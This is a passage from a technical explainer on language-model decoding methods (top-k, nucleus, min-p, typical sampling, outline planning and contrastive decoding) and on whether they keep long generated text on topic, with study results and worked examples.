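where $x$ is a whole continuation and $p(x)$ is the probability that the rule produces it. They took 48 prompts of 20 words each, ran every rule at five settings, and drew ten continuations of 30 tokens for each prompt and setting. Crowd workers saw five continuations of the same prompt at a time and labelled each from "Terrible" to "High Quality", which gave more than 38,000 paired judgments.

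At equal entropy, nucleus sampling, top-k and temperature performed similarly across a wide range. They differed only at low entropy, where the cutoffs are tight and quality is highest. In that range, nucleus sampling did better than top-k, and top-k did better than temperature. This fits the two worked steps, where no single k suited both.

That is the best evidence that adapting helps, but it comes from ratings of overall quality over 30 tokens. Some raters may have marked a continuation down for going off topic, but we can't tell from the scores how often. Drift that takes several hundred tokens to develop could not appear in text that short.

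### How strict is a given p?

The matched studies raise the question of which k corresponds to which p. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) helps answer it by checking whether a given cutoff would have allowed each token in 5,261 human-written passages from books, news and Wikipedia. The figures are averages over five models, from GPT-2 XL to the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2.

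| Cutoff | Human-chosen tokens it excludes |
|---|---|
| k=20 | 13.0% |
| k=50 | 8.1% |
| p=0.9 | 8.0% |
| p=0.95 | 3.9% |

By this standard, k=50 and p=0.9 are equally strict, and p=0.95 is about half as strict. Li, Holtzman and colleagues therefore compared a strict k with a loose p, which must explain some of the difference in prompt similarity. The Storium comparison was much fairer, since k=40 is only a little stricter than p=0.9, and the writers still found k=40 more coherent.

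In a separate analysis of three sizes of GPT-2, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that k=50 excluded 24.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 2.7% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". Content words give a text its subject, so a small k probably keeps text near its prompt partly by excluding words that would change the subject. It also excludes words that a good writer would have used to develop the original subject. This is an inference from which words were excluded, because the researchers measured neither topic nor drift.

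Zhou and colleagues instead matched the two rules by the risk measure described earlier, which counts excess tokens. On GPT-2 XL, k=64 and p=0.746 both have an average risk of 5. At that risk, top-k kept 29% of the candidates that the sentence openings required, and nucleus sampling kept 24%. The risk of nucleus sampling also varied more than three times as much from one opening to the next as the risk of top-k.

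The adaptive rule was less steady than a fixed k in this test, probably because every opening is the start of a sentence, where distributions tend to be flat and the nucleus grows large. On the flat worked step, p=0.95 keeps 2,500 tokens beyond the 500 that would be enough, a risk of 5, but those extra tokens add only a 5.3% chance of a bad draw.

Adapting the cutoff isn't itself the problem in that test. Mirostat, the rule from Basu and colleagues that adjusts k to hold surprise near a target, kept 33% of the required candidates at the same average risk, and its risk was nearly as steady as a fixed k's.

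### Later cutoffs

Most newer sampling rules are designed to follow the shape of the distribution more closely than nucleus sampling does. In Khanbayov and Kurban's side-by-side comparison, nearly all the rules keep some number of top-ranked tokens and differ only in how they choose that number.

Locally typical sampling is an exception. It computes the entropy of the distribution, which is the expected surprise at that step, and keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to it until their total probability reaches a set level τ. It can therefore drop the most probable token for being too predictable. Khanbayov and Kurban found that it did so on 8.8% of steps with τ=0.2.

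Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff is 0.045 when the top token's probability is 0.90, and 0.00009 when it is 0.0018. Li, Holtzman and colleagues had already used the same rule in 2022, with a fraction of 0.1, to limit the candidates in contrastive decoding.

Top-H keeps candidates from the top of the ranking only as long as the entropy of the retained distribution stays within a bound, which limits how uncertain the draw can be.

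Min-k ranks tokens by their scores before softmax and cuts where the scores drop most steeply. In the worked example of a flat step, the only drop comes after the 500th token, so min-k would keep exactly the suitable tokens. Changing the temperature doesn't move this cutoff, because it scales every drop by the same factor.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed two probability floors in 2022. Epsilon sampling drops every token below a fixed probability, and eta sampling lowers that floor when the entropy is high.

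| Rule | Peaked step: tokens kept | Chance of an unsuitable token | Flat step: tokens kept | Chance of an unsuitable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally typical, τ=0.95 | 3 | 0 | 3,000 | 5.3% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Epsilon, floor 0.0009 | 3 to 14 | up to 1.0% | 500 | 0 |

Min-p and the floor look very good here partly because each suitable token in the invented flat step is 90 times as probable as each unsuitable one. Probabilities in real distributions usually fall more gradually. If the unsuitable 10% were spread over 1,000 tokens at 0.0001 each, min-p would keep all of them, and the chance of drawing one would be 10%, the same as with no cutoff.

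Measurements on real text agree with parts of the table. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that locally typical sampling excludes the same share of human-chosen tokens as nucleus sampling at matching settings, 8.8% for both at 0.9 and 4.7% for both at 0.95. (These averages come from a second analysis, where the figures for nucleus sampling are slightly higher than those above.) An epsilon floor of 0.0003 excluded 4.2% and kept 91 candidates on average, while nucleus sampling at p=0.95 excluded a similar share but kept 211. The difference presumably comes mostly from flat steps, where the floor excludes thousands of very improbable tokens that a nucleus includes to reach its total. If bad tokens on flat steps cause much of the drift under nucleus sampling, a floor should reduce it without excluding more of the tokens people choose. Drift that comes from wandering between good words would remain.

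Locally typical sampling is the only one of these newer rules with a prompt similarity score published alongside one for nucleus sampling. Li, Holtzman and colleagues found that it scored lower than nucleus sampling in five of six settings, for example 0.43 against 0.46 for GPT-2 XL on stories. It departs furthest from taking the most probable tokens, and its text also stayed least close to the prompt, though it produced the most diverse text in five of the six settings.

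### The dispute over min-p

Among the newer rules, min-p attracted the most attention and the sharpest criticism. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) reported that it improved the quality and diversity of text on science questions, grade-school maths and creative writing. They focused mainly on high temperatures, where they say text from nucleus sampling becomes incoherent.

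The peaked worked step shows why min-p might help at high temperatures. Suppose the decoder applies a temperature of 2 before the cutoff, and that the probability within each band of ranks is spread evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary. The top token's probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.03, and the tail then holds most of the probability. Nucleus sampling has to keep about 47,000 tokens to reach a total of 0.95, and 96% of its draws are unsuitable, compared with 32% for k=40. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 still keeps only the three suitable tokens, because its threshold falls with the top token's probability. Few people have a reason to generate text at a temperature of 2, though, and the three rules give much closer results at a temperature of 1.

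Schaeffer (2025) writes in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that a Stanford doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that all sampling methods are roughly the same, and that selective presentation could make any of them look best. This led Schaeffer and two colleagues to re-examine the four lines of evidence for min-p, and they reached different conclusions from the original paper. They found that the human evaluations had left out some of the data, and that min-p's advantage on the benchmarks disappeared when they tried equally many settings for every rule. The re-examination took about 6,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

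The number of settings tried for each rule matters because benchmark scores are noisy. If each score has a chance error of about one point, the best of six equally good settings will score about 1.3 points above its true value on average, while a rule tested at one setting has no such upward bias. Schaeffer's side has the stronger argument on the benchmarks. Neither side bases its case on whether text stays on topic, so a rule that hasn't been shown to improve quality could still drift less than other rules at a high temperature.

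Khanbayov and Kurban show how hard such differences are to detect. On grade-school maths problems, they compared min-p at 0.05 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, using the same random draws for both. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, 73% of the paired outputs had diverged within 256 tokens and 94% within 1,024, yet the two rules led to almost the same share of correct answers. Detecting a difference of one percentage point between two rules, with one answer per prompt and no shared draws, would take roughly 15,000 to 24,000 prompts. All their tasks require short answers in maths or science, where the model has few other subjects to drift to.

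## Does planning whole sentences keep text on topic?

Planning seems to keep long stories closer to their subject, at least when the plan is a written outline. In two studies from 2022, readers judged stories written from an outline much more relevant and coherent than stories written straight through. The evidence for planning each sentence as a vector is weaker.

Planning could help with text that wanders from one reasonable subject to the next, which a cutoff does little to prevent. The system first chooses the subject of the next sentence, and random sampling then affects only the wording. In the earlier example of a flat step, 100 of the 500 suitable tokens could start a new subject. A model that conditions on a plan should give most of those 100 a low probability, whatever the value of k.

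### Predicting the next sentence as a vector

Wang and colleagues, whose endings for five-sentence stories came up earlier, call their method Sentence Semantic Regression. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector. They use BERT, a pretrained model that reads text and doesn't write it, and average the vectors it computes for the words of the sentence. They leave BERT's weights unchanged.
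2. A sentence-level model, built much like GPT-2, takes the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next one. This predicted vector is the plan.
3. A decoder the size of the small GPT-2 receives the plan and the words of the earlier sentences. It writes the new sentence token by token, using top-k sampling with k=20.

The sentence-level model learns by comparing its prediction $\hat z$ with the vector $z$ of the real next sentence. The simplest loss is $1 - \cos(\hat z, z)$, which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Wang and colleagues add a contrastive term, which also pushes the prediction away from $n$ sentences $z_i$ taken at random from other stories:

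$$\mathcal{L} = 2 - \cos(\hat z, z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\hat z, z_i)$$

The extra term matters a great deal. Without it, distinct-1 for the story endings was 0.080, compared with 0.138 for a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the method tended to produce common words. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose all the vectors have length 1, and several different sentences could come next. The average loss is then

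$$2 - \hat z \cdot (\bar z_{\text{next}} - \bar z_{\text{other}})$$

where $\bar z_{\text{next}}$ is the average of the plausible next sentences and $\bar z_{\text{other}}$ the average sentence from other stories. The best prediction points along the difference between the two. If the second average is missing, the prediction includes whatever all sentences have in common, and the decoder turns that into bland text. Subtracting it leaves what is particular to this story, which is roughly its topic.

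The calculation also shows a weakness. If two very different sentences are equally likely and their vectors are at right angles, the best prediction lies halfway between them. Its cosine similarity to each is only 0.71, and it may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

### Results at k=20

On story endings, the planning method had a BLEU-1 of 0.128, compared with 0.118 for the fine-tuned GPT-2, so it shared slightly more words with the original endings. The scores for four-word runs were nearly equal, at 0.0014 and 0.0015. The planning method also had a higher distinct-1, a measure of word variety, at 0.162.

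The gain in BLEU depended on the decoder seeing the earlier words as well as the predicted vector. With the vector but not the earlier words, BLEU-1 fell to 0.102, below GPT-2. In one of the paper's stories, Rex learns to skate so that he can play hockey. The decoder without the earlier words ended the story with a proud "Andrew", while the full version kept the name Rex. A vector seems to carry the gist of a sentence but lose names, and a story that changes its main character has arguably gone off topic.

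Another of their tests measures the plan itself. The model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings, only one of which fits. Choosing the ending nearest to the predicted vector was right 72.0% of the time, averaged over three sets of stories. Fine-tuned GPT-2, choosing the ending with the lower perplexity, was right 68.9% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The plan was therefore more accurate than GPT-2's word-by-word scoring, but it still picked the wrong ending for more than a quarter of the stories.

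Three people voted on each pair of endings in a comparison covering 100 stories. On logic, which covered consistency and coherence with the context, the planning method won 27%, tied 57% and lost 16%. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 16 would occur about one time in eight. The judges also preferred planning slightly on dialogue (21% to 18%) and on filling in a missing sentence (31% to 23%), so planning probably does give a small gain. On grammar, the planned endings won 2% and lost 6%.

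### Willie's shed again

GPT-2's four endings to the story about Willie's shed go in different directions, but in all four of the planning method's endings, the friends help with the shed. In one, "They helped put up the shed floor", and in another, "They helped haul the shed all out".

These endings are on topic but nearly identical. The sentence-level model predicts one vector per story, so every draw starts from the same idea and k can vary only its wording. This probably explains much of why the method's BLEU fell so little when Wang and colleagues raised k. The high distinct-1 is consistent with this because it is computed over the endings to all the stories together.

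The odd wording may have a related cause. A plan rules out most directions a sentence could take, so it should concentrate probability on fewer tokens at many steps. A fixed k lets in more unsuitable tokens at such steps, so a planned sentence could need a smaller k or an adaptive cutoff to be as well worded as an unplanned one.

The test also covers only one sentence. Willie, the shed and the friends are still in the decoder's context, and the story ends before a bad plan could affect the next one. Drift over several hundred tokens is a different problem, and the outline studies come much closer to testing it.

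### Outlines written in words

In *Re3*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. An instruction-tuned version of the model first used a short premise to write a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline. GPT-3 then wrote four 256-token passages for each point.

For every passage, the system built a new prompt containing relevant facts about the characters, the earlier outline points, a summary of recent events, the current outline point, and finally the previous passage word for word. Two smaller models then ranked several candidate passages, one by how well they followed the previous passage and the other by how well they matched the outline point. A final step tried to correct contradictions.

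The comparison system wrote from the premise and the story so far, with no outline. Three crowd workers compared each pair of stories and could choose either, both or neither. They judged 64.0% of the outlined stories relevant to the premise, compared with 44.0% of the others, and 60.0% to have a coherent plot, compared with 45.7%.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *DOC*, kept this framework and made the plan more detailed. Their system expands each outline point into smaller events, and those into smaller ones still, down to three levels. Individual events also list a setting and characters. Because the Re3 stories had sometimes ignored even a three-point outline, the new system also steers every token. A small model, the controller, estimates how well the passage would match the current event with each candidate token added, and changes the score $u_x$ of token $x$ before sampling:

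$$u'_x = u_x + w\,c_x$$

Here $c_x$ is the controller's adjustment and $w$ is the strength of control. Unlike a cutoff, the adjustment can move a suitable token above an unsuitable one that the language model ranked higher.

The controller's training targets drift directly. An early version learned from passages that either matched a summary or didn't, and it let long passages wander after a good start. So Yang, Klein and colleagues built examples that begin on the right subject and switch at a sentence boundary to text from elsewhere in the same story, and they trained the controller to reject the text after the switch. They also built examples that start on the wrong subject and end on the right one, to help the system return to the topic after drifting.

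The table gives the share of texts that judges found coherent and relevant. Each row is a separate head-to-head comparison, so the numbers aren't comparable between rows.

| Comparison | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Re3 / GPT-3 without an outline | 60.0 / 45.7 | 64.0 / 44.0 |
| Re3 / Re3 without its plan | 63.3 / 46.7 | 63.7 / 50.7 |
| Re3 / Re3 without ranking of candidates | 56.0 / 42.3 | 63.3 / 42.7 |
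| DOC / Re3 | 67.6 / 45.1 | 65.3 / 37.1 |
| DOC / DOC without the detailed outline | 73.5 / 61.8 | 64.7 / 41.2 |
| DOC / DOC without the controller | 70.6 / 62.7 | 73.5 / 52.0 |

For DOC, "relevant" means faithful to the outline point, so these ratings don't measure whether the outline itself followed the premise. The DOC comparisons also used passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from only 10 or 20 stories. The coherence differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

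Removing the ranking step hurt Re3 at least as much as removing the plan. Ranking reduces drift without any change to k, because the system discards candidates that wander off topic. If three in ten passages drifted, a perfect judge with five independent candidates would have no on-topic passage to choose only 0.2% of the time. Real judges are far from perfect, so the actual benefit is smaller.

The baseline in the first row was also limited by its prompt, which could hold only 768 tokens. The system cut older text from the front, where the premise was, so GPT-3 apparently had no access to the premise for roughly the last three quarters of a story of about 3,000 tokens. Some of the gain credited to planning may come from keeping the subject in the prompt.

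DOC included a fairer baseline on this point, with a prompt that always kept the premise and the current outline point, followed by as much of the recent story as would fit. Judges found 25.4% of the baseline's passages faithful to the outline point, compared with 78.9% of DOC's. This is good evidence that putting a plan in the prompt was not enough to make a 2022 model follow it.

### How an outline brings a story back

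An outline may help more by correcting drift than by preventing it. In one Re3 story, the plan has a student named Shannon fall through a time portal into the 19th century and meet a man named Jaxon. The story instead opens with Shannon hurrying to meet a friend called Hannah, and Jaxon turns up as Hannah's fiancé. Later passages return to the planned plot, and the story ends with Shannon vanishing from the 19th century. The prompt for each new passage included the outline point, which could steer the model back to the subject.

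In the simple model of slips and recoveries described earlier, planning whole sentences raises the recovery rate $r$. On peaked steps at k=640, raising $r$ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the share of texts off course from 72% to 20%, while lowering k to 40 instead cuts it only to 51%. If real texts behave at all like this, a reliable way to return to the subject would keep more of them on topic than a much stricter cutoff would.

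How often the reminder comes should then matter. If a story returned to its topic only at the start of a new passage, a drift that began within a 256-token passage would last about 128 tokens on average. DOC rebuilds the prompt after fewer tokens than Re3, and its controller acts on every token.

Even so, DOC's stories contained only 58.5% of the events at the lowest level of the outline, and 37.8% without the controller. Yang, Klein and colleagues found that stronger control made the text narrower and more repetitive, and a small k has much the same drawback.

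### Can the plan itself drift?

A plan drawn at random can wander just as a text can. Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language modeling via stochastic processes*, start from this idea. They treat text written without a goal as Brownian motion, a path in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. Their method, Time Control, replaces it with a Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed. If the first sentence has the vector $z_0$ and the last, sentence $T$, has $z_T$, the vector at sentence $t$ comes from a normal distribution with

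$$\text{mean} = z_0 + \frac{t}{T}\,(z_T - z_0), \qquad \text{variance} = t\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

The mean moves in a straight line from the first sentence to the last, and the variance measures how far the path strays from that line. For $T=20$, the variance is 5 at the tenth sentence and 0 at the last. Without a fixed end, it would be 10 at the tenth sentence and 20 at the last. So a sampled plan drifts further and further unless its end is fixed.

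The experiments gave this idea only partial support. Wang, Durmus and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write from such plans and forced it to continue past the normal end of a document. In conversations about restaurants, the lengths of the speakers' turns deviated from normal by 82% for ordinary GPT-2 and by 22% for the best version of Time Control. But repeating one fixed vector for every sentence reduced the deviation to 9%, so following the planned path can't explain the improvement. After publication they found that their original code had not used the goal when generating, and the corrected paper gives both sets of results. No method was consistently best at keeping sections in order. Neither length nor section order shows whether a document stayed on topic.

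Written outlines are protected differently, by their shape. In a chain, each point follows from the one before, so an error passes to everything after it. DOC's outline is a tree, in which each event expands a larger one above it. With three events under each larger one, three levels give 27 events at the bottom, each only three links from the premise. If each link had a 5% chance of leaving the subject, with no way back, on average 47% of the points in a chain of 27 would be off topic, compared with 14% of the 27 events at the bottom of the tree. DOC also discards badly formed or repetitive candidates, and for the first event under each point it picks the candidate most similar to that point.

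Yang, Klein and colleagues report that occasional errors in the detailed outline were particularly damaging because the draft built on them. But a person can read and correct an outline, which nobody can do with a vector. In 20 trials where people edited the plan for up to 15 minutes, they said DOC's passage followed their intentions better 80% of the time and Re3's did 17% of the time.

### Writing in sentence space

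Some newer models work with sentence vectors throughout instead of processing earlier text word by word. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) built one at Meta with up to 7 billion parameters. A fixed encoder, SONAR, converts each sentence to a vector, the model predicts the next vector, and a fixed decoder converts that vector to words.

They raise the averaging problem described above, which arises because one context may have many plausible continuations with different meanings. Their main answer is diffusion, a technique from image generation in which the model starts from random noise and refines it into a vector. Different noise can lead to a different next sentence. This restores the variety that Willie's endings lacked, but the model again chooses the subject at random, now once per sentence.

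Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, compared several such models with an ordinary token model on simple children's stories. Their own version predicts a sentence vector but learns from how well the decoder then predicts the real words. GPT-4o graded 512 stories for each, based on the first two sentences of a real story. For the largest models, of about 900 million parameters, the scores were:

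| Model | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Token model, beam search | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Sentence vectors by diffusion | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Sentence vectors by regression | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Planning in sentence space did worse here than writing token by token, and predicting a single average vector did worst of all. The sentence models had fewer weights to train (about 700 million for SONAR-LLM), but that can hardly explain a gap this size. They also received earlier sentences only as vectors, like the decoder that turned Rex into Andrew. The comparison doesn't cover top-k sampling, though. Dragunov and colleagues ran the token model with beam search and greedy decoding, which involve none of the random draws that planning is supposed to make safe.

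A larger model did better on summaries, where the source text already sets the subject. According to *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper*, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.4 for overlap with reference summaries of long documents, compared with 29.3 for Gemma-7B and 42.9 for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Projected Autoregression* (2026) predicts a vector for each token, then picks the token whose own vector is nearest. It can also revise the most recent vectors before fixing them. (The paper calls the number of revisable vectors K, which is unrelated to the k in top-k.) Its drift scores ranged from 0.884 to 0.952 depending on the version, compared with 0.906 for nucleus sampling. The best version repeated slightly more of its opening words at the end than nucleus sampling did, but the paper also reports lower relevance to the prompt than with ordinary generation.

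One of its samples shows that text can drift off topic even when tokens aren't drawn at random. The prompt was about humanity achieving something remarkable in the summer of 1969, and the model continued with the discovery that life divides into bacteria and eukaryotes. Adding noise to the vectors of the earlier text changed the continuation to one about a satellite launch. In both cases the model always took the nearest token, so the only randomness was in the vectors.

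Planning can also be part of training rather than a separate step. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* describes models of 3 and 8 billion parameters that learn to predict both the next token and a compact summary of the text still to come. One version of the summary is a list of the words that will appear. The model still writes one token at a time, so a sampler can still draw a word that doesn't fit the summary.

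### Asking a current model for an outline

Someone using a chat model in 2026 can get much of what Re3 provided by asking for an outline and then for the story. Re3 and DOC had to work within 1,024 tokens, but the premise, outline and whole draft now fit in the model's context, so many of those systems' extra steps are unnecessary. Their 20-point gains are also weak evidence of how much an outline adds today, because they partly reflect the harm done when the premise dropped out of context.

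An experiment to settle the question would compare three methods using the same model and the same k: writing directly, writing from an outline, and writing from an outline with a reminder of the current point before each passage. Direct writing should get as much computation as the other methods, for example by generating several drafts and keeping the best, since ranking alone helped so much in Re3. Running all three at k=40 and k=640 would show whether a plan makes the choice of k matter less. If drift comes mainly from reasonable word choices that gradually lead off topic, an outline should greatly reduce the difference in drift between the two values of k. If it comes mainly from bad tokens, an outline should help less, though it would still give the model something to return to.

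The outline and the story can also use different values of k. The outline is short and everything after it depends on it, so it makes sense to sample it with a small k, or to sample several and choose one, and to use a larger k for the sentences. On peaked steps, a 60-token outline has about a 45% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token at k=40 and a 78% chance at k=640, but a person can check an outline of that length in a few seconds.

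## Does contrastive decoding keep text on topic?

Contrastive decoding keeps text closer to its prompt than top-k or nucleus sampling, as measured by prompt similarity, and human judges found its text more on topic than text from nucleus sampling. The evidence dates from 2022 and covers models of at most 13 billion parameters. Most of the gain in prompt similarity seems to come from withholding the prompt from the small model that the method uses for comparison.

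### How the method chooses a token

Small language models loop, contradict themselves and drift more often than large ones. Li, Holtzman and colleagues use this by running a large and a small model side by side and preferring tokens that the large model rates much more probable. Each token's score is

$$\log P_{\text{large}}(x) - \log P_{\text{small}}(x)$$

"Contrastive Decoding: Open-ended Text Generation as Optimization" pairs GPT-2 XL with the smallest GPT-2, and Meta's OPT-13B with a 125-million-parameter version of it. Neither model in a pair needs extra training.

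In the paper's main example, the text has already mentioned Hawaii and Honolulu, and a good next token is "1961". The large model gives it a probability of 0.1. Greedy decoding repeats one of the place names, and sampling may draw "Washington", which makes no sense there. In the table, the large model's probability for "1961" and the whole "NetMessage" row come from the paper, and the other probabilities are invented.

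| Next token | Large model | Small model | Score | At least a tenth of the top probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.1 | yes |
| Honolulu | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.4 | yes |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 3.9 | yes |
| Washington | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.4 | no |
| NetMessage | 0.000000003 | 0.00000000000008 | 10.6 | no |

The score alone would pick "NetMessage", because a tiny probability can be thousands of times larger than an even tinier one. The score also undervalues easy choices. "Unicorn" consists of two tokens, "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. "Orn" therefore scores only 0.0006, lower than many bad tokens.

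Li and colleagues therefore first apply the min-p rule, with a fraction of 0.1, to the large model's probabilities as a plausibility check. With "Hawaii" at 0.30, the threshold is 0.03, which removes "Washington" and "NetMessage" and leaves "1961" with the highest score. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so it is chosen whatever its score. Whenever the top token has a probability above 10/11, it is the only one that passes, because all the others together have less than a tenth of its probability.

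On the peaked step in the earlier worked example, the rule leaves one token, so contrastive decoding picks the same token as greedy decoding. On the flat step, it leaves all 500 suitable tokens, and the small model's probabilities determine the choice among them.

Finally, a beam search with a width of five looks for the text with the highest total score. Nothing in this procedure is random, so a given prompt always produces the same text.

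### Leaving the prompt out of the small model's input

The large model receives the whole prompt and everything written since. The small model receives only the last token of the prompt and the new text. Write $c$ for the prompt and $t$ for the text that the small model receives. The score then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{large}}(x \mid c,t)}{P_{\text{small}}(x \mid t)} = \log\frac{P_{\text{large}}(x \mid c,t)}{P_{\text{large}}(x \mid t)} + \log\frac{P_{\text{large}}(x \mid t)}{P_{\text{small}}(x \mid t)}$$

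The first part measures how much the prompt raises a word's probability, so it is close to zero for words such as "the" that would be about as likely without the prompt. The second part compares the two models on the same input. If one model plays both roles, the second part is zero, and the method becomes an older one from dialogue systems that looks for replies with high mutual information with the preceding conversation.

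In principle, the pull of the prompt could also bring a text back after it has drifted. Both models would then give words on the new subject a high probability, so those words would score low, while words connected with the prompt would score high. In the simple model of slips and recoveries, this would raise the recovery rate $r$. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

### How close the text stays to the prompt

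Contrastive decoding had higher prompt similarity than every other method in all six of the paper's main comparisons. An appendix also gives scores for k=10, a harder test than k=50 because a smaller k should keep text closer to its prompt.

| Model and kind of text | Prompt similarity: k=10 | k=50 | Contrastive decoding | Diversity: k=10 | k=50 | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
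| GPT-2 XL, news | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 XL, stories | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| OPT-13B, news | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| OPT-13B, stories | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Lowering k from 50 to 10 raised prompt similarity by 0.02 or 0.03, but the text repeated itself more. Contrastive decoding produced higher prompt similarity and less repetition than k=10 in every row, so it does more than apply a stricter cutoff.

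(The row for OPT-13B on Wikipedia differs from the figures given earlier for k=50 and p=0.95. The paper's main results appear to list the scores for k=10 under k=50, and those for locally typical sampling under nucleus sampling. According to the appendix, the gap between k=50 and p=0.95 in that setting is 0.03 and not 0.09.)

About 20 crowd workers who had passed a qualifying round compared continuations from contrastive decoding and nucleus sampling. For coherence, they judged which continuation "stays more on topic with the prompt". Depending on the model and kind of text, they chose contrastive decoding in 56% to 71% of answers and nucleus sampling in 20% to 32%. On average, they chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often. Its advantage in fluency was smaller, at 1.4 times, and for GPT-2 XL's stories they found nucleus sampling more fluent, by 49% to 40%.

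The printed samples show that text can stay on topic and still be bad. Given a prompt with the dimensions of a hangar, OPT-13B with contrastive decoding keeps describing the hangar, but writes that the crew parked aircraft nose to tail "to prevent them colliding in flight". Given a prompt about a co-director of the American Indian Movement of Colorado, it lists one defunct organisation after another, with invented acronyms. Nucleus sampling, with the same model and the Colorado prompt, moves on to nights out in Colorado and then to Christmas toys in Stockton.

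### Which part does the work?

Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gain: the search avoids unlucky random draws, large models are more coherent than small ones, and the small model is not given the prompt. Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, help separate these explanations.

To test how much the search matters, the researchers replaced it with random draws, using softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text, prompt similarity hardly changed, falling from 0.69 to 0.68. On stories it fell from 0.64 to 0.59, still well above the 0.46 for nucleus sampling. Most of the gain in prompt similarity therefore remains without the search. Judges leaned towards the search on coherence, by 53.5% to 42.4% with GPT-2 XL and 46.5% to 37.4% with OPT-13B. These percentages fit 99 comparisons per model, and with that many, a lean this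 large across both models would arise by chance about one time in seven.

These draws are much less random than those in top-k sampling, though. Softmax makes each token's sampling probability proportional to the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign it. In the table above, the ratios of the three plausible tokens are 3, 1.5 and 50, so "1961" comes up 92% of the time.

Giving the small model the whole prompt had a much larger effect. GPT-2 XL's prompt similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.63 on news, from 0.69 to 0.60 on Wikipedia and from 0.64 to 0.53 on stories. These scores are within 0.02 of those for k=50, so in this setup contrastive decoding stays about as close to its prompt as ordinary top-k sampling does.

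Yet the judges found the full method more coherent in 42.4% of comparisons and the version with the whole prompt more coherent in 40.4%. A test of this size would miss a true 60-to-40 preference more than half the time, so a moderate effect remains possible. Still, a difference in prompt similarity of 0.06 to 0.11 had no clear effect on their judgments here, and the differences between k=50 and p=0.95 are only 0.02 to 0.05. Staying closer to the prompt also seems unlikely to explain why judges strongly preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling.

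The small model's own tendency to drift probably matters little either. Li and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 on looping text that the large model had produced with beam search, then used that copy as the small model. Prompt similarity was 0.70, 0.70 and 0.63 on the three kinds of text, almost the same as before. They also scored Wikipedia passages directly. The average score per token was 0.21 for repetitive text, 0.59 for sampled text and 0.62 for human text, so the score separates repetitive text from human text far better than it separates sampled text from human text.

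### The plausibility rule without the contrast

The method fails without the plausibility rule. Prompt similarity drops to 0.23 and perplexity rises to about 200,000, which means the output is close to random tokens. (Another results table in the paper lists a much milder effect, but its figures for this row are identical to those for giving the small model the whole prompt, so they are probably a copying error.)

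The paper doesn't include the opposite test, sampling with the plausibility rule but without the small model, which would show how much of the benefit comes from removing unlikely tokens. It does note that with a uniform small model, one that gives every token the same probability, the method reduces to choosing the most probable text. That text loops, so this case doesn't settle the question.

Contrastive decoding is used to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. It compares the model's normal output with its output on, for example, a blurred image. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that the plausibility rule alone accounts for nearly all the improvement over sampling on yes-or-no questions. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes", the wrong answer, 8.8%. The rule's threshold is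 9.12%, a tenth of the top probability, so it removes "yes" without any contrast.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to full captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. On an error score for mentioning absent objects (lower is better), the vision model Qwen2.5-VL scored 31.2 with full sampling, 28.8 and 29.6 with two contrastive methods, 23.5 with the plausibility rule alone and 22.8 with greedy decoding. The rule alone also beat both contrastive methods on a second model, but only one of them on a third. Replacing the contrast with random noise of similar size did not worsen the results.

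An invented object in a caption is a little like drift, since the input doesn't support it. But as in translation, the input limits what the model can reasonably write, which is why greedy decoding does so well on captions. In a story, greedy decoding loops. Contrastive decoding's comparison with a small model seems to prevent that, whatever else it contributes.

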